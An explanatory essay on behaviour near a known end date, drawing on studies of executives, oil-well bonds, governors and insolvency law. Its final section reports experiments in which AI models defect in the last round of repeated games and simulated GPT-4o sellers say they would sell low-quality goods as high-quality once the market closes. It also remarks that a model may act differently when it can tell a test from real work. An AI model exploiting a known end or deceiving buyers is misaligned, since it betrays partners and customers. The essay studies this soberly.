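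The calculation behind this method is simple. Let *I* be average investment and *p* the share of firms that removed vesting periods in 2005. The effect of removing them is

$$\frac{I_{\text{early deadline}} - I_{\text{late deadline}}}{p_{\text{early deadline}} - p_{\text{late deadline}}}$$

For instance, 20 percent of firms with the early deadline might remove vesting periods in 2005, compared with 10 percent of the others. If average investment is $1 million lower among firms with the early deadline, the estimated cut in investment is $10 million for each firm that removed vesting periods because of its deadline. The estimate does not cover firms that would never have removed them.

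Dividing by a small number also magnifies mistakes. If the rule lowered investment by $500,000 at every firm with the early deadline for some reason unrelated to vesting, the true effect of removing vesting periods would be only $5 million.

Ladika and Sautner estimate that the median firm that removed vesting periods cut investment by $14 million. Over the next year, its chief executive exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the resulting shares. In an earlier draft, Ladika and Sautner (2014) estimated a cut of $3 million in capital spending alone and a fall in research that was not statistically significant. The evidence that firms cut investment is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much they cut. In the draft, they also found no difference in investment before the rule between firms with different deadlines.

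The rule's effect on reported earnings is a more serious concern. Cronqvist, Ladika and Sautner (2018), in *Limited Attention to Detail in Financial Markets*, found that analysts and investors lowered their valuations of firms that began recording options as an expense, although underlying profitability had not changed. An executive could have cut investment to support reported earnings and limit this reaction. Removing vesting periods avoided the expense for old options but not for new grants, so some of this pressure remained.

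The rule also made leaving cheaper for executives. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) found that it allowed chief executives at the 723 firms to keep 33 percent more options on departure, and that voluntary departures rose from 5 to 21 percent. In *Do top executives behave myopically?*, Sautner (2016) had reported a smaller rise, from 6.9 to 11 percent. Some executives may therefore have cut investment because they planned to leave, and others because they planned to sell shares and stay. Both groups would be responding to a shorter horizon, one set by the date of departure and the other by the date of the share sale.

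### Illness and bereavement

Personal misfortune can shorten an executive's horizon without any change in the firm or the contract. In *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019) searched news reports for American chief executives who became seriously ill, or had a close relative fall seriously ill or die, between 1992 and 2015. They found 60 cases in which the executive stayed long enough to study. These executives left sooner than other chief executives.

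Compared with similar firms, the affected firms cut research spending by 0.75 percentage points of assets and capital spending by 1.84 points. But they paid more to shareholders, and their operating results and share prices improved. Aktas and colleagues found no increase in executives' pay or earnings manipulation. They concluded that the executives had become more efficient, perhaps because people with less time left in a job have less reason to build an empire or hoard cash.

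This is useful but not conclusive evidence that a horizon response need not be opportunistic. Cutting research raises profits immediately, and a short-sighted executive would also want the share price to rise. Illness also affects more than the horizon, since a sick or grieving executive has less time for new projects and may care about different things. The study also excluded 16 cases in which the firm had a new chief executive within a year, which probably included some of the executives whose horizons had shortened most.

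### Sorting exits by cause

When researchers have no external end date, they can try to exclude exits that performance may have caused. Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, began with 5,420 changes of chief executive at 2,991 American firms and identified 211 in which the previous executive had died, become ill, or retired after a year of stock returns above the industry median. They also examined other groups in which the previous executive was unlikely to have been fired, such as 1,032 changes that left the rest of the top team in place.

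Investment followed the same pattern in all these groups. As a share of the firm's existing capital, it was about 6 percentage points lower in a new executive's first three years than later in the tenure. This gap appeared even when the predecessor had died or retired after good results, so a crisis that forced out the predecessor cannot fully explain the low start. The finding adds to Murphy and Zimmerman's evidence on how successors behave.

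But the study sorted executives by how their predecessors left. An executive who took over after a death may still be fired ten years later, so the study does not remove reverse causation from the final years of his tenure. To study those years, a researcher would have to sort executives by how they themselves left.

Pan and colleagues' finding that investment rises over a tenure is compatible with Xu's finding that it falls over a contract, because a renewal resets the contract but not the tenure. An executive in his sixth year may be in the first year of his second contract. Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of investment declined as executives gained control over their boards. For example, investors reacted less favorably to acquisitions made late in a tenure. If this decline is typical, some investment cuts near the end of a tenure would benefit the firm.

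Sorting departures by cause is difficult because firms rarely give the real reason. Pan and colleagues could not classify 60 percent of departures as either forced or unlikely to be firings. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted every departure after age 65 as a retirement, which would include any executive the board had quietly pushed out.

Including only retirements that follow good results removes many disguised firings, but it also selects on the behavior under study. It excludes executives who neglect the firm until its shares fall and keeps those who raise the share price by cutting research.

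More elaborate ways of sorting exits have the same problem. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* describes a score for how likely a firm is to have pushed its executive out, based on signs such as short notice, an unexplained departure and a weak share price. The score may detect firings that a firm conceals in its official announcement. But it includes the share price, so a researcher who keeps only low-scoring exits is again choosing executives partly by their results.

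### Unexpected exits and announcement dates

Unforeseen exits provide a check. An executive who dies in an accident did not expect to leave, so his last two years should show no horizon response. If research falls by 2 percent before fatal accidents and by 7 percent before planned retirements, the 2 percent fall must have another cause. The remaining 5 percentage points are an estimate of the horizon response, provided the two groups of firms would otherwise have changed in the same way.

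The vesting study provides indirect evidence of this kind. Investment fell when vesting schedules predicted more share sales, but it was almost unrelated to executives' actual sales, which included some they had not planned. This is what one would expect if executives respond only to dates they know.

Some executives anticipate exits that look sudden to others. Aktas and colleagues give the example of Sergio Marchionne, the head of Fiat Chrysler, who died in July 2018. He had been receiving treatment for cancer for more than a year, but the company learned the details only after his death. If executives like him respond to their shorter horizons, the decline before supposedly unexpected exits will include some of that response. Subtracting it from the decline before planned exits will then understate the horizon response.

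Another check is whether performance was steady until the firm announced the exit, which suggests a horizon effect, or was already falling, which suggests decline. But the agent may have learned about the end well before the announcement.

Suppose a board tells its chief executive in March that he will leave the following year, he cuts research in June, and the firm announces his departure in September. If researchers measure from the announcement, the cut seems to come three months too early to be a response to his shorter horizon, even though he had already known for three months that he was leaving. In the accounting study, some boards approved the removal of vesting periods late in the fiscal year, but Ladika and Sautner think managers probably expected it by late 2004 or early 2005.

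Rumors are a further difficulty because decline can cause them. Staff who see orders falling may guess that a plant will close and start looking for other jobs. Their horizon has shortened, but only because the plant was already doing badly. Quarterly accounts can also make an earlier decline look like a response to the closure announcement. If a firm loses its largest customer in May and announces a closure in June, both events fall in the same quarter's accounts.

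Besides using the date on which the agent learned of the end, researchers can compare people at the same firm who learned at different times. If head office knew in March and the branches in September, a horizon response should begin at head office first, while a general fall in demand should affect both at about the same time.

### Why the cost is easier to judge when the firm carries on

The studies of contracts, vesting dates, the accounting rule and personal misfortune all found lower investment when executives' horizons shortened. Their weaknesses differ, so a single error is unlikely to explain all the results. Such designs can show that executives respond to a shorter horizon, but not that every departing executive cuts investment, and Cazier's finding of no research cuts before retirement still stands. Boards can prepare for a retirement, and some executives care about what they leave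 behind.

It is easier to tell whether a cut harms the owners when the end date is a vesting date than when it is a closure, because the vesting of an executive's shares doesn't change the value of the firm's projects. The $10 million research project that earns $3 million a year from its third to its tenth year still returns $24 million to a firm that carries on, so canceling it because shares vest in June costs the owners money. If the firm will close in two years and nobody else can use the research, the project returns nothing, and canceling it saves $10 million.

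Postponing the project costs much less than canceling it. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the project is worth about $3.2 million more than it costs, and a three-month delay reduces that gain by about $76,000. The vesting study found that investment partly recovered, so the owners' loss may be much smaller than the temporary fall in spending, unless a competitor takes the opportunity first.

Later share prices provide some evidence of harm. In a 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner found that firms that had removed vesting periods underperformed the market by about 14 percent over two years, after adjusting for risk. In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (2017), Edmans, Fang and Huang found that firms were more likely to buy back shares or announce acquisitions when executives' equity vested, and that worse long-term returns followed. Executives also sold their own shares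 soon after using company money to buy the firm's stock, which makes it hard to believe that they thought the stock was undervalued.

Other evidence is more favorable to short horizons. *Short-Term CEO Pay Isn’t Always a Mistake* describes a study in which the cost of insuring a firm's debt against default for one year fell by roughly 4 percent after its executive's pay became more short-term. Share prices did not fall. Lenders may gain when an executive avoids risky long-term projects, especially at a firm that could run out of cash. Shareholders may also gain if the firm would otherwise go bankrupt. An observer therefore needs to know which projects the executive cut and whether the firm could afford to wait for them to pay off.

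## Which actions change and who pays for them

A researcher can show, for example by assigning end dates at random, that a near end date changes behavior. The change could still be efficient wind-down, opportunism or a mixture of the two. To tell how much of each there is, the researcher has to look at particular actions.

| What to observe | Efficient wind-down | Opportunism | Same prediction? |
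| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance scores near the end | Fall | Fall | **Yes** |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the agent, or people with no claim on it | Someone to whom the agent owes a duty | No |
| Disclosure | No need to hide the cut | Concealment while the victim could still react | No |
| Existing promises | Kept, or broken with compensation | Broken without compensation | No |
| The end moves further away | Spending resumes | Good conduct resumes | **Yes** |
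| The agent posts a bond | No change | Less of it | No |

Postponing the end by a long time should reverse both kinds of cut, so it wouldn't tell them apart. If the closing shop gets another year on its lease, the owner will fix the freezer because the repair now has time to pay off, and a dishonest owner will start paying refunds because she needs her customers again. A shorter extension might separate the two. The $900 repair breaks even after 45 days, but a customer who brings in $2 of profit a month takes ten months to repay a $20 refund. Moving the closing date from one month away to three should therefore bring back the repair but not the refund. An observer would need to know how long each action takes to pay off to use this test.

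Disclosure is informative mainly when the person who stands to lose could still do something about it. An honest owner may keep the closing date quiet so that her staff don't leave early, and a dishonest one can be open once customers have no way to retaliate. But a company rarely needs to misdescribe a cut to save money. *Managerial decision horizon and corporate greenwashing* studies listed Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021 and finds more greenwashing (making a company's environmental record look better than it is) where managers had shorter horizons. Part of the effect came through lower environmental investment. Investing less might have been sensible for some of these companies, but that would not explain why they misrepresented their environmental record.

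### The bond test

A bond is money or another stake that an agent forfeits if it breaks a promise, even if it has already left. A closing shop might deposit $5,000 with the town council, which would use it to pay customers whose refunds the shop refused. The deposit gives a dishonest owner a reason to pay refunds in her last week, without giving any owner a reason to order stock that won't sell before the shop closes.

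Let *Y*₀ be average performance without a bond and *Y*₁ average performance with one. The drop as the end approaches is

$$D_0 = Y_0(\text{distant}) - Y_0(\text{near}) = W + O$$

without a bond, and

$$D_1 = Y_1(\text{distant}) - Y_1(\text{near}) = W + U$$

with one. Here *W* is efficient wind-down plus anything else that the bond does not affect, *O* is the opportunism that a near end brings out when there is no bond, and *U* is the part of it that survives the bond. Subtracting the second drop from the first gives

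$$D_0 - D_1 = O - U$$

Efficient cuts appear in both drops and cancel. If the bond stops all the cheating, *U* is zero and the difference equals *O*.

In the invented towns A and B, a near closing date lowered scores by 8 points. Most of the drop came from sensible cutting back in town A and from cheating in town B. Suppose the landlord who assigned the leases by lottery now holds a second lottery to decide which shops must post a bond.

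| Percentage of customers served without a complaint | Town A | Town B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bond, three years left | 90 | 90 |
| No bond, two months left | 82 | 82 |
| **Drop without a bond** | **8** | **8** |
| Bond, three years left | 91 | 91 |
| Bond, two months left | 84 | 90 |
| **Drop with a bond** | **7** | **1** |
| **Difference between the drops** | **1** | **7** |

In this example, a bond makes every owner a little more careful, including those with three years left, and so adds one point to all the bonded shops. A researcher who compared only the shops about to close would find gaps of 2 and 8 points and overstate the opportunism in both towns.

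The test needs a lot of data because it combines four averages, each with its own error. If scores vary between shops with a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error with 100 shops in each group is about 4 points either way. That is enough to detect the cheating in town B but not the single point in town A. Reducing the margin to one point would take 1,600 shops per group.

The bond also has to be large enough. An owner who cares only about money keeps a promise when

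$$g < F + pB$$

where *g* is what she gains by breaking it, *F* is the future business she would lose, and *p* is the chance that she forfeits an amount *B*. In the last week *F* is zero. If only half of cheated customers would make a claim, the forfeit for each $20 refund must exceed $40. The total matters too. An owner with 400 such refunds outstanding gains $8,000 by refusing them all and can lose only her $5,000 deposit.

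A bond that covers the wrong conduct causes a less obvious error. Suppose it covers refunds but not repairs that customers have already paid for. An owner who skimps on those repairs will do so with or without the bond, so comparing the two cases doesn't reveal the skimping, and it looks like efficient wind-down. Selling a worn freezer "as seen" also still happens under the bond, because it breaks no promise. The drop that remains under a bond is therefore not all efficient.

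The test also assumes that the bond doesn't change the value of investments. An owner whose spare cash is in the deposit may not be able to afford a worthwhile repair. If she would forfeit the bond over any complaint, she will fill shelves that ought to be empty in the last week. The bond then prevents a sensible cut, which the test misclassifies as opportunism. To avoid this, somebody has to write down beforehand what the shop owes its customers, so the test still requires a judgment about duty even though it removes the need to guess at motive.

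### Bonds on Texas oil wells

The closest thing to this test comes from the oil industry. A firm that has finished with a well must plug it, sealing it so that it doesn't leak. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. If the firm goes bankrupt or vanishes first, the well becomes an orphan and generally stays unplugged unless the government pays. Firms take too little care when bankruptcy will spare them part of the cost, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

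Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required all oil and gas producers to post a bond. The rule took effect in March 2002 and applied to each firm when it next renewed its annual license, in a month assigned by the state. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that before the rule, firms exiting the industry left about 0.08 orphan wells for each lease they operated. Afterward they left about 0.025. The total fell from about 16 orphan wells a month to about 3.

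This is only half of the bond test, since it compares departing firms with and without a bond. The other half hardly matters here, because a well is an orphan only if no firm is responsible for it, so a firm that stays in business leaves none. Taken at face value, the figures mean the bond prevented about two thirds of the orphaning. The share of departing firms that left orphan wells fell by nearly the same amount when Boomhower measured it against Louisiana, so a national change in the industry doesn't explain the fall.

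But selection may explain some of the change. The share of producers leaving the industry rose from 9.2 percent in the year before the rule to 14.9 percent in the year it took effect. Among the smallest fifth of firms it rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent, while among the largest it stayed at about 7 percent. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Firms that left before their renewal date never posted a bond, so the later figures exclude some of the firms with the worst records.

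The bond also changed which wells were worth operating. Output at the smallest 80 percent of firms fell by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Most production moved to larger firms with better records, but some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower notes that the cost to society of the production that stopped may have exceeded its benefit. If a well makes money only because the state will pay to plug it, closing it is no loss under the joint rule. But the fall in orphan wells then reflects both fewer marginal projects and better conduct.

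Firms can also avoid plugging a well by selling it before it runs dry. In the year of the Texas rule, the smallest 60 percent of firms transferred 15.6 percent of their leases, compared with 9 percent in nearby years. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, examined such sales in four states and found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms.

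Small firms may buy old wells because they can run them more cheaply, or because they can avoid the cost of plugging them by going bankrupt. In an interview for Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage said that the pattern of sales fits both explanations, so the researchers looked at what happened to the wells afterward. Wells that had changed hands produced about as much as others, but once they stopped producing, they were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after the sale.

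That is evidence, though not proof, that sellers were shedding the duty to plug wells, since firms may sell wells that are unusually expensive to plug. The researchers adjust for depth, age and other influences on cost, but a seller may know about a damaged casing that isn't in any database.

Many bonds are also too small. In Armitage's example, a well costs $50,000 to plug and has a bond of $5,000 to $10,000. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2019 that 84 percent of the bonds it could link to wells in federal records were probably too low to cover cleanup. A researcher who found that bonds this small made no difference would learn little about why firms abandon wells.

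### Overhead at Chinese companies

Chief executives rarely post bonds, but share ownership and watchful directors may partly substitute for them. Fang, He and Conyon (2018), in *The CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China*, studied 1,278 listed companies whose top executive left between 2003 and 2011. They measured managerial slack, meaning wasteful spending that managers control, as overhead above the level predicted from each company's sales, growth, industry and other characteristics. The measure includes items such as travel, vehicles, office supplies and consultants, but excludes administrative salaries.

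Slack was about 4 percent higher in an executive's last two years than in the two years before, or 3 percent higher excluding forced departures. At the average company, the increase came to between 2.3 and 3.1 million yuan, compared with average executive pay of about 0.5 million.

Efficient wind-down means spending less, so it cannot explain a rise in travel and car expenses. The rise could still be harmless, because the measure also includes consultants, lawyers and training, and a company changing its leader may need more of all three. Fang and colleagues found that higher slack preceded lower profitability and share returns the following year, which suggests waste. But that result covers slack at any time, and handover costs in the final two years could still be legitimate.

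Overhead also falls slowly when business deteriorates, so a company in trouble can have excess overhead without anyone wasting more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for falling sales and profits and tested whether high slack led to the executive's dismissal. They found no significant link, which makes that form of reverse causation less likely.

They then compared companies with weaker and stronger safeguards.

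| Safeguard | Rise in slack where it was weaker | Rise where it was stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private rather than state control | 4% | 1%, not significant |
| Executive owns shares | 4% | 1%, not significant |
| At least a third of directors independent | 15% | 2%, borderline |

Subtracting the right-hand column from the left is similar to the bond test. For boards, the difference is 13 points. If boards had been assigned to companies at random, this difference would estimate how much slack better oversight prevents.

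Chinese regulators required listed companies to make at least a third of their directors independent by June 2003. Companies below that level afterward were breaking the rule and probably differed from others in more than their boards. The 15 percent figure also depends on little data, 923 annual records from 528 companies, or fewer than two each on average. Because the method compares each company with itself, a company with only one record adds nothing to the estimate.

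The evidence on share ownership is weaker still. Fang and colleagues tested directly whether the rise in slack differed between executives with and without shares and found no statistically significant difference, although the differences for boards and state control were significant. Many of the executives who owned shares were founders, who may care about their companies' future for other reasons. A similar objection applies to Dechow and Sloan's finding that American executives with more stock cut research less.

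Executives can also influence their own oversight. One who plans to spend heavily in his last years on the job may have used the previous ten to fill the board with friends. His plan would then explain both the weak board and the high spending, and replacing a few directors might change little. A reform that changes boards at some companies before others, on dates unrelated to their executives' plans, would give better evidence of how boards affect spending than a comparison of companies as they are.

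### Politicians with careers ahead of them

One study of US governors found that term limits affected the behavior of only those who had long careers ahead. This is the reverse of what we would expect if career prospects also worked like a bond. In that case, term limits would affect a governor who hopes to enter the Senate less than one who is about to retire, because she still has voters to please in her last term.

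That result doesn't necessarily mean that ambitious governors behave worst in their last term. Suppose a 45-year-old governor works hard for re-election because a second term would help her reach the Senate, and her effort adds 8 points to her approval rating. In her last term, only the Senate is at stake, and her effort adds 3 points. A 68-year-old governor wants one more term and then retirement. His effort adds 2 points in his first term and none in his last.

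| Points added by effort | First term | Last term | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long career ahead | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Short career ahead | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The younger governor's effort drops more than the older governor's, but she still works harder in her last term than he does. If a researcher treated her career as a bond and subtracted her drop from his, the estimate of opportunism would be minus 3 points. The test fails because her ambition also makes re-election more valuable to her, so it raises her effort more in the first term than in the last. A proper bond would not add to the value of re-election. It helps to look at how much effort people make near the end as well as how far their effort has fallen.

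Career length is not random either. Parties promote governors who seem capable, so a governor may have a long career ahead because she is good at the job. Governors of different ages also differ in experience and energy. Comparing governors by career length therefore mixes these differences with the incentive to please future voters, much as comparing first and last terms mixes incentives with competence.

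### Payments and transfers before bankruptcy

Courts face a similar problem when a company fails and its creditors ask where the money went. They cannot randomize end dates, and debtors rarely write down their motives. American bankruptcy law therefore relies largely on dates, prices and past habits.

One set of rules concerns preferences, which are payments that favor one creditor over the rest. Under section 547 of the US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* (2024), the trustee, who collects the bankrupt's property for the creditors, can generally recover a payment on an existing debt if

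- the debtor was insolvent when it paid,
- it paid within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or within a year if the creditor was an insider such as a director or relative, and
- the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation without the payment.

Suppose a bakery company has $10,000 in cash and owes $10,000 each to a flour mill and to the owner's brother. Six months before filing for bankruptcy, it pays the brother in full. In a liquidation, each creditor would have received $5,000, ignoring costs. Because the brother is an insider, the trustee can recover the $10,000 and split it equally between him and the mill. If the bakery had paid the mill instead, the mill could have kept the money, because the 90-day period that applies to creditors who are not insiders had not begun.

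None of these conditions involves motive. The US Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 58 Avoidance Powers* notes that until 1984 the trustee had to show that an insider had reason to believe the debtor was insolvent, but Congress dropped that requirement. The law presumes that the debtor was insolvent throughout the last 90 days. The brother's payment came earlier, so the trustee would have to prove insolvency.

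The ordinary-course defense protects a creditor who shows that the debt was normal for both sides and that the debtor paid it in the usual way. "Usual" can mean consistent with the two businesses' past dealings or with ordinary business terms. A mill that always received $800 at the end of the month can keep the last $800, but one that normally waited 30 days may have to return the money if it got paid in two days by threatening to stop deliveries. Checking a payment against past dealings is the legal equivalent of comparing a firm with itself. According to the Senate report on the original law, Congress wanted to discourage "unusual action by either the debtor or his creditors" as bankruptcy approached, and to leave normal financial relations alone.

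A preference can be innocent. The bakery owed its creditor the money, and the payment only moved a loss from one creditor to another. Recovering the payment restores equal treatment but doesn't show whether anyone acted with guile, so a count of recovered preferences would be a poor measure of opportunism.

The rules on fraudulent transfers come closer to separating opportunism from efficient wind-down. Under Section 548 of Title 11 of the US Code, the trustee can undo a transfer made in the two years before the filing if the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The trustee doesn't have to prove intent if the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was insolvent, became insolvent as a result, had unreasonably little capital left, or expected debts it could not pay. A bakery that sells a $12,000 van to the owner's cousin for $2,000 probably hasn't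 received reasonably equivalent value. If the cousin pays $12,000, creditors lose nothing, whatever the owner intended.

Price matters here for the same reason it did in the freezer sale. The law also protects a good-faith buyer up to the amount he paid, so the cousin who honestly thought the van was a bargain could claim his $2,000.

When a trustee alleges actual intent, the court can look at surrounding signs, which lawyers call badges of fraud. Barnes Walker's *Section 548*, a law firm's glossary entry, mentions transfers to insiders. Another familiar sign is a debtor who keeps driving a van after supposedly selling it. According to a paper from SBLI, an institute for bankruptcy lawyers, some bankruptcy courts require "clear and convincing" evidence of intent, whereas a trustee who relies on an inadequate price need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

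These rules cover payments, property and new debts, but not effort. A bakery that stops cleaning its ovens has transferred nothing, so the trustee can recover nothing under either section. The two-year look-back period is also short compared with some of the time horizons in the studies of executives. Trustees can sometimes go further back under state law, which allows four years in Florida.

### Wrongful trading in Britain

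British law deals more directly with what directors do before a company fails. Under section 214 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a court can order a director to contribute to a failed company's assets if, at some point before the winding up began, the director "knew or ought to have concluded" that there was no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation or administration. The director is not liable if he satisfies the court that from then on he took every step he ought to have taken to minimize the loss to creditors.

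Under the words "ought to have concluded", the court does not have to establish what the director actually believed. It asks what a reasonably diligent person would have concluded with the skill expected of anyone in that job and any extra skill this director had. An experienced accountant therefore cannot argue in defense that a novice would have missed the signs.

The rule addresses a kind of opportunism in which a company spends more instead of less. Suppose a company owes £100,000 and has £40,000 left. Its owner-director could spend all of it on a promotion that has a one-in-four chance of bringing in £120,000 and otherwise brings in nothing.

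| Expected amount received | Close now | Run the promotion | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creditors | £40,000 | £25,000 | −£15,000 |
| Owner | £0 | £5,000 | +£5,000 |
| Both together | £40,000 | £30,000 | −£10,000 |

The owner gains from the gamble because the creditors bear the loss if it fails. A wrongful trading claim can make her liable for that loss. Purnells' *Wrongful Trading* (2025), a guide by insolvency practitioners, explains that the claim equals the growth in the shortfall to creditors after the date when the company should have stopped trading. If the promotion fails, the shortfall rises from £60,000 to £100,000, so the owner could owe £40,000. With a three-in-four chance of failure, her expected gain of £5,000 becomes an expected loss of £25,000. The threat of a claim works like a bond, but only if she has £40,000 to lose.

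It also allows an efficient wind-down. If a bakery spends £3,000 finishing Christmas cakes that customers will collect for £8,000, the shortfall shrinks and there is nothing to claim, even though it kept trading after its position was hopeless.

Timing is often the hardest thing to establish, as it is for researchers who need to know when an executive learned he was leaving. *Wrongful trading revisited*, from the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, explains that directors must put creditors' interests first once a company is insolvent or at serious risk of it. The same promotion could therefore be an ordinary business risk in March and a breach of duty in June. A liquidator who picks too early a date may lose the case. Davis's *Learning from the mistakes of others* discusses two claims in which liquidators recovered nothing.

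Court records are also a selected sample, because section 214 applies only to companies that went into insolvent liquidation, and a separate section of the Act covers those that entered insolvent administration. If 100 owners took the gamble above, about 25 would pay their creditors in full and never come before a judge. The other 75 would look reckless in hindsight, although they had made the same choice as the 25.

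## What AI agents do when they know the end date

Judges and liquidators have to work with the failures that happen, and each company fails only once. An experimenter who works with AI agents can decide when a task ends and run it many times, which lets her rule out two rival explanations for bad behavior near the end. If she fixes the end date beforehand, the agent's behavior can't have caused the ending, so reverse causation is ruled out. She can also rule out selection by giving one copy of a model ten rounds and another copy a hundred, then comparing them in round ten, because the copies were identical at the start.

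Researchers can still lose both advantages. A simulated company that goes bankrupt stops early, so its end date depends on its performance. Comparing different models brings selection back, since models can differ as much as managers do. The agents also have to know the end date. An agent that doesn't know how many rounds there are can't respond to the last one, so its steady play isn't evidence of how it would behave if it knew.

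### The last round of a ten-round game

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 standard games from economics, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version of that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round and everything that had happened so far. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the two moves, so that a model wouldn't simply react to the word "cooperate".

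The table covers five of the models in ten-round games. It pools results from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, such as one where players pay into a shared fund.

| Percentage of games in which the model cooperated | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
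| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in 33 of 61 games to cooperating in none. The drop is too large to be chance, and it wasn't a reaction to the other player. The larger models in this study played against simple programs that don't change their rules when the end is near, such as "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

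Against tit for tat, defecting only in round ten is also the highest-scoring plan. It earns 32 points, because the program has no round left in which to retaliate. Cooperating throughout earns 30, as does defecting from round nine onward, and defecting from the start earns 14.

Efficient wind-down can't explain the drop, because every move in these games earns its points immediately. In any round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and the other player loses 3. Affonso also used a harsher version in which a lone defector gets 7 points, so defecting on a cooperator raises the players' combined score from 6 to 7. That increase is available in every round, so it can't explain a drop near the end either.

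That leaves something close to opportunism, but without a duty to breach. Gemini 3 Pro had made no promise, and its opponent was a few lines of code that could not be harmed. A model's choice here might not predict whether it would pay a refund to a real customer, especially if it can tell a test from real work.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Human players in comparable games usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round, so 57 percent is high. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be inclined to reason backward from the end.

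Opus 4.6's decline from 100 percent cooperation to 57 percent in round ten may also have little to do with the game ending. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated, and less than 5 percent of the time after the other player had defected. Some of the programs it faced always defect, and a model that stops cooperating with them will cooperate less after round one, however long the game is. Opus 4.6 could therefore still have been cooperating in round ten with nearly every opponent that had just cooperated. Separate last-round figures for cooperative and uncooperative opponents would show whether it was.

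As with a manager's tenure, a slow decline over these ten rounds could be a response to the approaching end or to earlier rounds. Running the same model in games of 10 and 20 rounds would show which, because round ten is the last round of one game and the midpoint of the other. A collapse in a single round, like Gemini 3 Pro's, is convincing evidence of a response to the end even without that check.

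GPT-5 Nano is a small example of selection. Neither it nor Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the last round, so someone who saw only that round would group them together. But GPT-5 Nano had hardly ever cooperated in earlier rounds, so its behavior barely changed at the end.

Average scores can also hide how a model responds to a known end date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated at nearly the same rate over whole games, 69 and 71 percent. In the last round, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 59 percent of the time. A company that replaced one with the other could not see this difference in the averages, and one model's last-round result is weak evidence about the next model's. The larger models played each program only once per game, so small differences between them may be noise.

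### Sellers who said they would cheat

The simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* resembles the closing shop more closely, because its sellers can deceive buyers. In each run, ten sellers and ten buyers, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and how to advertise them. The platform based prices on the advertised quality, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

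| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 | $2 |

Switching from the first row to the third earns the seller $2 more and costs the buyer $8. These amounts are the same in every round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, so a drop in quality near the end would not be efficient wind-down. Unlike in that game, the seller has also told the buyer something false.

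In every round, the researchers asked each seller a hypothetical question outside the game. They asked whether it would switch to low quality to maximize its final profit if the market were to close after that round and its reputation were to disappear. The sellers answered yes all 500 times over five runs.

The question was leading. It included a motive, and the sellers were already under instructions to treat maximizing profit as their sole objective. The "yes" option also didn't mention lying, and selling low-quality goods as low-quality goods is honest, although it wouldn't maximize profit. When sellers were asked what they would do while buyers' ratings were still delayed, the corresponding option was to "act dishonestly", and only 16 percent chose it. The difference between 16 and 100 percent may be due partly to the end of the market and partly to the wording.

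The sellers' behavior in the last round doesn't match what they said. The researchers report how many goods of each quality the sellers made in each round, but not how many were counterfeits (low-quality goods sold as high-quality). Low-quality goods peaked at about 48 units in round one, then stayed between 10 and 13 a round. High-quality goods never averaged fewer than 13 a round. If all ten sellers had acted on their answers, they would have made no high-quality goods in round ten.

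The late increase in reasoning about deception doesn't settle the matter either. It appeared in the explanations sellers gave when they had chosen to list counterfeits, so it measures how they justified cheating, not how often they cheated. The published figures don't show whether counterfeits made up a growing share of the dozen or so low-quality units in each round.

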